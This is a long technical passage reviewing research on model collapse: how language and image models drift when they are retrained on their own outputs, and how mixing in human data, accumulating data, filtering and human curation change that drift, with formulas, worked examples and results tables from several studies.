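Drift has no preferred direction, whereas selection does. In Riis's model, a generator may look ahead and favour words whose continuations are likely to pass some test. If p(a | c) is the ordinary probability of word a in context c, and w(a | c) is the chance that a continuation starting with a passes, the new probability is

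q(a | c) = p(a | c) w(a | c) / Σ_b p(b | c) w(b | c).

Suppose two words are equally probable, and their continuations pass a test 90 and 30 per cent of the time. Keeping only the samples that pass changes the words' probabilities to 75 and 25 per cent. If the next model learns these probabilities and the test stays the same, the first word rises to 90 per cent in round two and 96 per cent in round three. Sampling noise in 10,000 draws would move its share by only about half a percentage point a round. For common outputs, a consistent preference in the test or the reviser soon outweighs drift, but the rarest outputs can still be lost to either.

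Selection preserves different things depending on the test. Riis calls publication descriptive when generators reproduce the text's existing statistics, and normative when their output must meet a standard such as correctness. He proves that the stable outcomes of descriptive publication contain no structure longer than the context the generator learns from. Some normative rules can maintain longer structure.

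He illustrated this with an artificial language of five symbols, a model that learned sequences of three, and text blocks of length five. After 40 rounds under the descriptive rule, the KL divergence between the real blocks and those the short-context model would produce had fallen below 0.00001 bits. Under the normative rule, it settled at 2.57 bits out of a possible 4.64. But the normative publishers supplied 80 per cent of each round's data, and they drew it from a fixed target distribution. The run therefore shows that a steady outside supply of structured text preserves structure, which is much easier than having a model preserve it by judging its own drafts.

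### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues ran their language model experiments on OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its average perplexity from 115 to 34. Then they cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this process up to the ninth generation and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

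In one setting, each model after the first trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, with none of the original text. The paper plots each generation's perplexity on real test text and summarises the change as a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This wording is ambiguous, but it more likely means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points than from 20 to 28, because the starting value was 34. In the other setting, each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. These runs also used ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping original text.

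The researchers also scored the generated texts with the first model. Later generations produced more text to which it gave high probability, but also a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have produced. The models were therefore losing variety and adding errors of their own. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

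Repeated phrases could have caused the decline, so the researchers reran the experiment with a penalty on them. The later models became worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original runs. The penalty had pushed each model towards less suitable continuations, which then became training data for the next.

The experiment is a poor measure of pure sampling error because it used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the best. Beam search leaves out improbable continuations, so it would remove much of the tail even with unlimited data. The prompts had the opposite effect, because every generation continued human-written passages from the original WikiText-2, which tied the output to human subjects and wording. A loop that also generated its own prompts might drift faster.

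### Image models and scaling laws

Alemohammad and colleagues, whose image generator is the disputed case of collapse described earlier, studied training loops that used only synthetic images and loops that also included real ones. According to Suresh and colleagues, Alemohammad's group also showed that the variance of a repeatedly refitted Gaussian tends to zero. The group called the decline "going MAD".

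A later paper, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), defines the term. A chain is fully MAD if its expected distance from the real data grows without limit. The problem is mitigated if the distance stays bounded, and prevented if the final model is at least as good as the first. By this standard, an error that doubles and then levels off counts as mitigated. According to the paper, no closed loop was known in 2024 to prevent the decline without outside knowledge, such as a verifier that selects the synthetic data.

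Tail loss also changes how much additional data helps. A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its training set grows, and *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) treats model collapse as a change in such laws. As a simple invented example, suppose a learner memorises every fact it sees, and the i-th most common fact comes up with a probability proportional to 1/i². After 10,000 human examples, it fails on about 0.7 per cent of questions, and after a million, on about 0.07 per cent. If its examples instead come from a model that knows only the 100 most common facts, it fails on about 0.8 per cent after 10,000 examples and 0.6 per cent after a million. More of this data cannot lower the failure rate any further, because the missing facts never appear.

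A developer who watched only the early part of the curve could easily miss the difference. Xie and Hu list flattening or bending scaling curves among the signs of collapse. One cause they name is the use of low sampling temperatures and other decoding settings that cut off improbable tokens, so a model that has kept its rare knowledge may still leave it out of the next training set.

### Replayed sampling noise

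The theory predicts slow drift, but some experiments have found repeated phrases within a few rounds. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one such case to the program that drew the random numbers. To be able to repeat a run exactly, developers often give such a program a seed, a number that fixes its draws.

At each step, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, draws a random number q_v from an exponential distribution for every token v. It then outputs the token with the largest ratio p_v/q_v, where p_v is the token's probability. For a single prompt, this selects each token with probability p_v. But if a developer uses the same sampling settings, including a fixed seed, for a whole batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every prompt. A token that receives a very small q_v at step five is then likely to appear at step five in many unrelated texts.

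If a token has probability p and its random number is x, the sampler chooses it for about exp(−x(1 − p)/p) of the prompts. With p = 0.1 and x = 0.05, that is 64 per cent instead of 10. Suppose each round of fine-tuning moves the token's probability halfway to this share. If every round uses the same seed, x stays at 0.05 while p rises, and after three rounds p reaches 81 per cent. With a new x in each round, p would rise in some rounds and fall in others, with no change on average. Reusing the seed therefore turns random drift into steady selection of whichever tokens the seed happens to favour.

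To separate the effect of sharing random numbers within a batch from that of repeating them in later rounds, Liu and Han compared four ways of setting seeds. Each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a quality filter left 2,100 continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured the share of distinct four-word sequences, which began at 0.98 or higher. After three rounds, two StableLM models had these scores:

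| One seed for the whole batch? | Same seeds in every round? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss required both conditions. Of the eight models tested, all with 1 to 4 billion parameters, seven fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 when the whole batch reused one seed, but stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. Using a new shared seed for each round was safer, but in two of three longer chains, a single phrase had still spread to 15 and 30 per cent of the texts by round eight.

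The phrase that came to dominate the smaller StableLM model's output appeared in none of the prompts, and in none of the first-round texts generated with independent seeds. By the third round it was in every text. When the researchers sampled from the same trained weights with a separate seed for each prompt, the share of distinct sequences rose from 0.153 to 0.822, but 46 per cent of texts still contained the phrase. Much of the apparent collapse therefore came from how the texts were sampled, and the rest came from what the model had learned by then.

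Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published study of model collapse that fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B. In one round of the study's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies one sampler call would produce. Liu and Han do not estimate how much this affected the study's results. Replayed noise probably does not explain the *Nature* experiment, since ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

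The evidence is limited because most conditions used a single chain of small models and one training recipe, and the loss did not appear in the two StableLM models at a temperature of 0.7. Still, the remedy is easy, since a developer only needs to derive a different seed for each prompt and round.

Independent seeds did not stop all deterioration. In five of the eight models, the GPT-2 Large perplexity of the outputs rose by between a third and about 100 per cent over three rounds, consistent with the slow accumulation of errors that the theory describes. The other three models became incoherent. By the third round, 93 per cent of the texts from Granite 3.3 2B contained long runs of brackets and punctuation, although the share of distinct four-word sequences in its output stayed close to 1.

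## How human data in the mix limits the drift

Most of the losses described so far build up in the replace regime, where each round's samples replace all earlier data and only the first model trains on human text. In the accumulate regime, developers train each new model on the original human text and the samples from every earlier round.

### An exact comparison in linear regression

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two regimes using linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024). Each human data point pairs d input numbers, x, with an output y = x·w* + noise, where w* holds the d true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T such points by least squares. It then generates new outputs for the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from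 those.

Under replacement, the nth model's expected squared error on human data, not counting the unavoidable noise, is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n.

Under accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The formulas assume that the inputs are independent and equally spread, and that T is at least d + 2.

The error stays bounded under accumulation because the nth training set is n times as large as the first. Round i supplies 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted weights only 1/i as far as it would under replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. With 10 weights, 111 points a round and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. The hundredth model's error is 10 under replacement and 0.163 under accumulation, even though human data make up only 1 per cent of the accumulated training set.

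However, accumulation leaves the first model's error at full strength in all later models, because every synthetic sample derives from that model and no new human data are added to correct it.

Part of the benefit comes from the growing dataset. If the nth model instead learns from n times T samples, all generated by its predecessor, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hundredth model's error is about 0.52, and the error keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of n. Slightly faster growth in the dataset is enough to keep the error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports simulations in which purely synthetic samples that grew as t^1.1 prevented collapse in simple one-parameter models, while samples of constant size did not. A likely reason, based on the regression formula, is that the sum of 1/k^1.1 has a limit. But that limit is about 10.6, so a developer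 without human data would need ever larger samples and still have roughly ten times the original error.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the accumulation result to a wider class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard assumptions, the human share of the data can shrink toward zero without collapse if the number of samples per round grows slowly with the number of rounds. It also constructs artificial models that break these assumptions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even though they would learn the true distribution from enough human data.

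### Language models trained on children's stories

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested the two regimes on small language models with 9 to 126 million parameters. In each round they trained a new network from random weights on TinyStories (a 470-million-token set of simple stories), on model-generated samples that replaced it, or on both together. The table gives the average −log probability per token on held-out stories, so lower is better. In the "larger replacement" column, the synthetic dataset grew to match the size of the accumulated one.

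| Model | First model | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace | 4th, larger replacement | 10th, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

The sampling method matters a lot under replacement. In the low-temperature run, perplexity rose from 6 for the first model to about 19,000 for the tenth, because sampling at temperature 0.3 removes improbable words in every round. When the original stories stayed in the training set, the same sampling had done almost no harm by the fourth model.

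Loss fell under accumulation, probably because the later models trained for longer rather than because the synthetic stories were as useful as the originals. When the researchers used a fifth of the stories, three passes over them brought the first model's loss down to 1.99. One pass over the same stories plus three synthetic sets brought loss down only to 2.28.

The original stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment measures drift away from machine-written text with a small vocabulary. Human text has a much longer tail of rare content that could be lost, and average loss is a poor measure of what happens in the tail. For example, the same group repeatedly retrained an image generator on photographs of faces. Under accumulation, its error rose only slowly and its pictures still varied in major features such as gender. But it seemed to stop generating details such as glasses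 when it made pictures from scratch, though it could still reproduce glasses and hats in a photograph it was given.

### A fixed training budget

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute each round. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore studied a third regime, in which all data stay in a pool but each model trains on a random subset of constant size. They first confirmed the contrast between replacement and accumulation in other settings, including the Gaussian example from the previous section.

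With M samples per round and the maximum-likelihood estimate, accumulation cuts the expected variance in round k by a fraction of only 1/(Mk²), instead of 1/M every time. Multiplying the remaining fractions over infinitely many rounds gives the limit that Kazdan and colleagues prove:

E[σ²_t] → σ²_0 · sin(π/√M)/(π/√M).

For M = 100 this is 98.4 per cent of the original variance, whereas replacement eventually removes all of it. The mean also stops drifting, and its expected squared error settles at 1.6 per cent of the original variance. This is about π²/6 times the error of a single fit, the same constant as in the regression result.

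With a fixed budget, the loss on real data ended up between those of the other two regimes in all five settings tested, including instruction fine-tuning and pre-training on TinyStories. It typically levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. A rough calculation for the simplest case, estimating an average, helps explain this. Each model adds noise from the subset it was trained on, but its samples join a growing pool. The squared error therefore settles at about three times that of a single fit, compared with 1.64 times when each model trains on the whole pool.

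For the fine-tuning test, the researchers used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and about 12,500 examples from an instruction-following dataset. Loss on the original data rose over ten rounds under replacement but not under accumulation. This test is closer to the revision loop than pre-training on stories is, though it has no reviser. If the sampler reused its random seeds, as in the Gemma 2 27B data that Liu and Han examined, part of the rise in loss under replacement could be an artefact of the software.

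Kazdan and colleagues found that adding a small amount of synthetic data lowered the loss when human data were scarce, but any amount raised it when human data were plentiful.

### A reviser with a consistent preference

All of these bounds apply to errors that are equally likely to go in either direction. But revision changes answers in a consistent direction, often on purpose, and accumulating data is less effective at limiting this drift.

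This example reuses the invented medical question and assumes that the starting probabilities (60 per cent direct, 30 per cent hedged, 10 per cent refusal) come from human answers. It also assumes that the reviser stays fixed and the model learns its training distribution perfectly. Under accumulation, each round adds as many revised answers as there were human answers at the start. In another regime, half of each round's data is human and half is the latest revisions. The table gives the percentage of refusals.

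| Round | Replace | Accumulate | Half human every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 42 | 24 | 23 |
| 5 | 71 | 33 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 41 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 62 | 25 |

Accumulation slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Random errors from different rounds partly cancel, so their squares add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which has a limit. Changes in the same direction add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. After 1,000 rounds, refusals would reach 76 per cent and keep rising towards 100. Accumulation still helps a great deal in a short loop. By round five, refusals are at 33 per cent, instead of 71 per cent without it.

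The slowdown also requires each round to add little data compared with the pool. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier image study by Martínez and colleagues in which models deteriorated despite accumulation, but apparently only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as had already accumulated. The newest samples then always make up two thirds of the training set, so any consistent error in them keeps its influence.

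With a constant human share h, the drift does have a limit. The policy follows

π_{t+1} = h · p_human + (1 − h) · π_t K,

and for h = 0.5 it settles at about 0.33 direct, 0.42 hedged and 0.25 refusal. In the limit, the model answers like a human whose answer has gone through a random number of revisions: none half of the time, one a quarter of the time, two an eighth of the time. The average number is (1 − h)/h, which is one revision at h = 0.5 but nine at h = 0.1, where refusals settle at 68 per cent. Every human answer keeps at least a fraction h of its original probability, so KL(human ‖ model) cannot exceed log(1/h).

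The shift can be substantial even when it is bounded. At h = 0.5 the divergence is only 0.16, but direct answers have lost almost half of their probability and refusals are two and a half times as common as in the human data. Human data also limit changes that the trainer wants. If direct answers to this question were dangerous, a training set that was half human data would keep them above 30 per cent however good the reviser was.

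### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that even a small fraction of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in human data generally doesn't prevent it. This seems to contradict the accumulation results.

They also used linear regression, but with a single training set, of which a fraction p is synthetic. The synthetic outputs follow slightly wrong weights. Let c² be the average squared difference between the outputs that the wrong and the true weights give for the same input. When the number of examples n is much larger than the number of weights d, the error on human data is approximately

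σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term, as an ordinary scaling law predicts, but not the second. If p and c² stay constant, the error levels off at p²c² however large the dataset becomes, which the paper calls strong model collapse.

The floor can be very low. With σ² = c² = 1 and 10 per cent synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 100 examples per weight. With 1 per cent, the example Dohmatob and colleagues give, the floor is 0.0001, and the first term reaches it only at 10,000 examples per weight. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1 per cent for the same result, which would put the floor at one millionth. Under the theorem, any constant fraction of synthetic data, however small, produces a floor, but a developer might never have enough data to notice it.

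Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the number of samples per round and study what happens after many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues mix the data once and study what happens as the dataset grows, with the synthetic share and its error held constant. In the first setting, the synthetic data are wrong only because the earlier models were trained on limited samples, so the error shrinks toward zero as the number of samples per round, T, grows.

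Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a model collapsed if its error grows without limit over the rounds, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues consider it collapsed if additional data stop helping. A model whose error levels off slightly above the human-data baseline has collapsed only in the second sense.

The constant error is the more realistic assumption for self-revised outputs, because collecting more revisions doesn't remove the reviser's preferences. A reviser that corrects human mistakes also raises c², so the resulting floor isn't always harmful.

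The experiments support the theory only in part. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of BabiStories, a machine-written set of 2.2 million children's stories, and imitations of those stories generated by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but they did not observe this in the language models, only in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, where noise in the synthetic labels made the data worse.

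When trained on purely synthetic stories, language models with 18 and 24 layers did better than a 12-layer one up to about 10 billion tokens but worse beyond 30 billion. The theory predicts such a reversal because a network that is large relative to its data is less affected by the synthetic errors, while with plenty of data, a larger network learns those errors more precisely.

Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the error floor either. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them tends to zero, which amounts to discarding them. Dohmatob and colleagues had more success when each new model generated the synthetic part of the next mixture while the human share stayed constant. The initial synthetic error is then multiplied by p² each round, where p is the synthetic share, and the ordinary scaling law returns. But in simulations with half human data, five rounds still gave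 worse results than training on the human half alone. If the human share falls towards zero, the error grows by a constant amount each round, as in the replace regime.

### One human data point per round

At the other extreme, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) proved in *Lost in Retraining* that a single real data point can prevent collapse for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal distribution, the Poisson distribution and the coin toss. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in May 2026.

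Exponential families have the form f(s | θ) = exp(Σ_a θ_a φ_a(s))/Z(θ), where the functions φ_a are fixed and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A maximum-likelihood fit uses only the averages of the φ_a over the data. When a model is repeatedly trained on its own samples, each average drifts at random, like the word shares in Riis's model. Each average stops drifting once its φ_a has the same value for all samples.

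Now let each round's data contain M of the model's own samples and m samples from a real distribution q. For large M, the parameters no longer get stuck but keep fluctuating, and their long-run density is proportional to

exp(−2m · KL(q ‖ f_θ)),

provided that this expression has a finite total. In some models m = 1 is enough, even if M is enormous. Sampling noise changes the averages by a variance of order 1/M per round, and the real data pull them back by a fraction m/M. Because both effects shrink at the same rate, M determines how fast the model moves but not where it spends its time.

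In the theorem, every round receives a real data point. This condition is easy to miss in Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, which reports that adding a single human-made data point to the training data prevents collapse. One human example in the first round and none afterwards would leave the later rounds in the replace regime.

A model that avoids collapse in this sense can also drift far from the human data. Suppose a fraction q of human answers have some yes-or-no property, such as containing a warning. Under the formula, the model's own rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 2mq and 2m(1 − q). If half of all human answers contain a warning and each round includes one human answer (m = 1), the model's rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. It never gets permanently stuck at either end, but it is no guide to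 the human rate.

Human data protects rarer properties less well. If 10 per cent of human answers contain a warning and each round includes only one human answer, the model's rate of warnings is below 1 per cent about 46 per cent of the time. With 100 human answers per round, the rate typically stays within two or three percentage points of 10 per cent. An output that occurs once in 10,000 human answers would need tens of thousands of human answers per round for similar protection.

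The theorem is hard to apply to language models for two further reasons. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. A network can memorise one example without changing how it answers anything else, whereas in an exponential family every data point enters the same few averages. The theorem also assumes that the model trains on its own unrevised samples. With the reviser from the medical example, refusals would still rise to about 99.5 per cent if one answer per thousand were human.

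The paper also shows that a prior or regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can prevent collapse without any human data. This worked in a model of magnetic spins but not for a Poisson distribution with an exponential prior, where the mean still fell to zero. Developers often use a related method in the revision loop, penalising the model for moving away from a reference model.

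### Rephrased and invented text in pre-training

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, tested mixtures at a much larger scale, using more than 1,000 language models and 100,000 GPU hours. It compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: existing text that a model rephrased and textbook-style material that a model wrote.

Rephrased text alone trained models no faster than web text did. A mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same validation loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. Textbook-style text alone led to notably higher loss in many subject areas, especially at small budgets. The best proportion of synthetic data varied with model size and data budget, and for rephrased text it was around 30 per cent. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better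 training data.

A speed-up of this size shows that adding synthetic data can be far better than discarding it within realistic budgets. This is consistent with the theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues, which concerns the limit of unlimited data and allows an early gain followed by a plateau. Rephrasing plausibly works better than invention because the human original supplies the facts, as a good draft does for revision. In the self-revision loop, however, the model also writes the draft, so a revised answer contains no human information beyond what the model has already learned and what the prompt provides.

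The study also covers only one generation of synthetic data. Nobody used the resulting models to rephrase the next training set, so the 30 per cent figure isn't a safe limit for a repeated loop.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Pre-training on the web resembles the accumulate regime, since old human pages remain online as machine-written ones are added. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10 per cent showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

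Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over one third. This figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. However, it is consistent with the 35 per cent that Dolezal and colleagues found in a separate study based on the Internet Archive.

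The detector also makes mistakes. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages, so roughly one percentage point of the current total may be false alarms or older machine-written text. The share also varies by source. In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.4 per cent of .com pages and 4.6 per cent of .org pages, but about 1 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who gives more weight to university and government pages would therefore take in less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

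Some of the models' habits already appear in the pool. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023. The phrasing "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though it was still rare. A future model that learns from these pages will reproduce some of these habits even if its developers never train it on its own output.

None of this is evidence that a deployed model has collapsed. Live Science states that collapse hasn't happened in any actively deployed system, but gives no source. Collapse into gibberish would be hard to hide from users. Tail loss would be much harder for outsiders to detect, because they would need to know which rare outputs an earlier version of the model could produce, and developers seldom publish the training data or successive checkpoints needed for that comparison.

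## What filtering and self-given rewards do to the distribution

Human data limit drift by diluting the model's own output. Most revision loops also filter that output, so the model learns only from answers that pass some test. A program may check the result, a person may pick a favourite, or the model being trained may judge its own answers. Each kind of filter changes how often different answers appear in the training data, and every further round repeats the change.

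### Filtering as reweighting

Let r(x, y) be the probability that the filter accepts answer y to prompt x, and leave revision aside for the moment. The accepted answers follow

q(y | x) = p(y | x) r(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of p(y | x) r(x, y) over all answers, is the overall acceptance rate for the prompt. Riis's formula for selection among words has the same form. If the model fits q perfectly and the filter stays the same, the next round multiplies by r again. After t rounds,

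p_t(y | x) ∝ p_0(y | x) r(x, y)^t.

If a filter always accepts one of two equally common answers and accepts the other half the time, the odds favour the first by 2 to 1 after one round and 32 to 1 after five, which leaves the second with a 3 per cent share. Answers that the filter accepts equally often keep their original ratio, so an ideal filter doesn't narrow the choice among them. Sampling error still narrows it, and a strict filter increases that error by leaving fewer examples per prompt.

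Repeated filtering also magnifies small mistakes in the filter. If the filter always accepts a fluent wrong answer but accepts an awkward right one only 80 per cent of the time, the odds shift towards the wrong answer by a factor of about 3 after five rounds and about 9 after ten.

If r is always 0 or 1, however, r^t equals r, so only the first ideal round changes the distribution. An exact answer key, for example, would remove every wrong answer in that round.

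The formula for p_t is also the exact solution of the earlier KL-penalised objective when the reward is log r, β is 1/t and the reference is the starting model. So five rounds of filtering and refitting lead to the same policy as one run of reinforcement learning with β = 0.2, and fifty rounds to the same policy as one with β = 0.02. Each round in effect weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, although the developer never changes a setting. An answer that the filter always rejects has a reward of minus infinity, so its probability is zero however strong the penalty is.

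Adding human data to each round anchors the model to a fixed distribution again. Suppose people give the two answers in the first example equally often, and half of each round's data is human. The favoured answer's share then settles at 64 per cent instead of approaching 100 per cent. With 10 per cent human data, it settles at about 90 per cent.

### When people pick their favourites

The image service Midjourney offers users four pictures per request, and they enlarge the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when developers repeat this. In their model, the generator draws K samples, and a person picks sample y_k with probability

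exp(u(y_k)) / Σ_j exp(u(y_j)),

where u measures how much people like a sample. For large K, each round multiplies the probability of y by exp(u(y)), up to a constant. In that limit, t rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning with reward u and β = 1/t, even though nobody writes down a reward and the training never uses the rejected samples.

A small K weakens the effect, because one round can multiply a sample's probability by at most K. For any K of at least 2, the average of exp(u) rises each round by at least

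((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(u)] / max exp(u).

Progress is therefore fastest while the samples differ a lot in appeal, and it stops when they are equally appealing. In the limit, the model produces only the samples with the highest u, in their original proportions. If two styles tied for most popular, both would survive, and a slightly less popular third would disappear.

Mixing human data into each round prevents this. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of exp(u) still rises above its starting value, while the model's distance from the human data stays bounded. If λ is the ratio of curated samples to human ones, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then

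KL(model ‖ human) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The condition means that curated samples make up less than 1/K of the data. Choosing can multiply a probability by at most K, and mixing then multiplies the result by the curated share of the data. If that share is below 1/K, the product is below 1, so the growth can't compound. With four pictures per request and 20 per cent curated data, the bound is log 4, or about 1.39. When half the data is curated, the theorem gives no bound, and only the earlier bound on KL(human ‖ model) applies.

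Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a generator of small images from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. Each round, the generator made 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 of them, picked by simulating a user's choices. When the simulated user preferred aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the simulated user preferred images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the generator was retrained on real images plus a curated set half as large, the proportions stayed roughly equal, and average confidence still rose before levelling off.

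The theory assumes preferences are fixed and sincere. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated attackers who manipulated the choices, and a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model's output. It names drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as risks, and proposes a method for choosing the share and composition of the reference data to steer the loop's eventual outcome.

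### When the filter is the model itself

When a model filters its own outputs, training the model also changes the filter. The critic in Qi and colleagues' puzzle study accepted 26 of 50 correct answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted answers would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.24. Starting from 59 per cent accuracy, one ideal round would give 64 per cent, and five would give 81 per cent if the critic's two acceptance rates stayed the same. If training instead led the critic to accept right and wrong answers equally often, the factor would be 1 and filtering would not improve accuracy, even if the critic still rejected most answers.

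Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) prove a theorem in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that if a self-filter gives the same acceptance probability to everything the model is likely to write for a prompt, training on the accepted answers is identical to training without a filter. This is because a constant acceptance probability r cancels out of the filtered distribution p·r/Z. The theorem doesn't show that self-filters end up giving uniform scores.

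A self-filter can also fail in the opposite way, by favouring answers the model already finds probable. Suppose it accepts each answer with a probability proportional to the answer's current probability. Each round then squares the odds between any two answers. Two answers at 60 and 40 per cent move to 69 and 31 after one round, and to 96 and 4 after three. With the starting model as a fixed filter, the first answer would reach only 84 per cent after three rounds, because the filter would not favour it more strongly each round.

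A model's judgement can replace an external reviewer if the two agree closely enough. Song and colleagues prove that if their probabilities of accepting any given answer never differ by more than ε, and the reviewer accepts at least a fraction z of the output for each prompt, the distributions of answers they accept differ by at most 2ε/z in total absolute probability. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5 this is 0.2, so at most a tenth of the probability lies on different answers. A stricter reviewer requires closer agreement, because if it accepts only 10 per cent of the output, the same ε allows up to half of the probability to lie on different answers.

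### Four code models over five rounds

Song and colleagues compared external filters with self-filters on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these for 3,000 steps. One arm had no filter. The two external filters were "Compile", which accepted programs that Python could compile, and "Quality", which rejected programs shorter than 50 tokens or too repetitive.

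The two self-filters each kept a quarter of 20,000 programs. "Perplexity" kept those to which the model assigned the highest probability. "Binary" kept those with the highest score for the word "good" relative to "bad" when the model judged them.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks that run each program against tests. The last five columns give scores after round five, with the best in bold.

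| Model and benchmark | Start | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | **10.4** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| StarCoder2 3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | **17.1** | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
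| SantaCoder 1.1B, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | **6.9** | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | **12.7** | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| StarCoder2 3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | **17.2** | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Code Llama 7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | **21.4** | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every arm ended far below its starting point. On LiveCodeBench, a third benchmark with harder problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8 per cent to zero without a filter, and none of the filters kept it above 1 per cent.

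Song and colleagues' table gives little support to their conclusion that stable recursive training requires external verification. Three of the four models had their best final HumanEval+ score with the Binary self-filter, and two models did best on MBPP+ without a filter. The researchers acknowledge that none of the filters wins consistently. No arm was stable, so the experiment can't show what stability requires.

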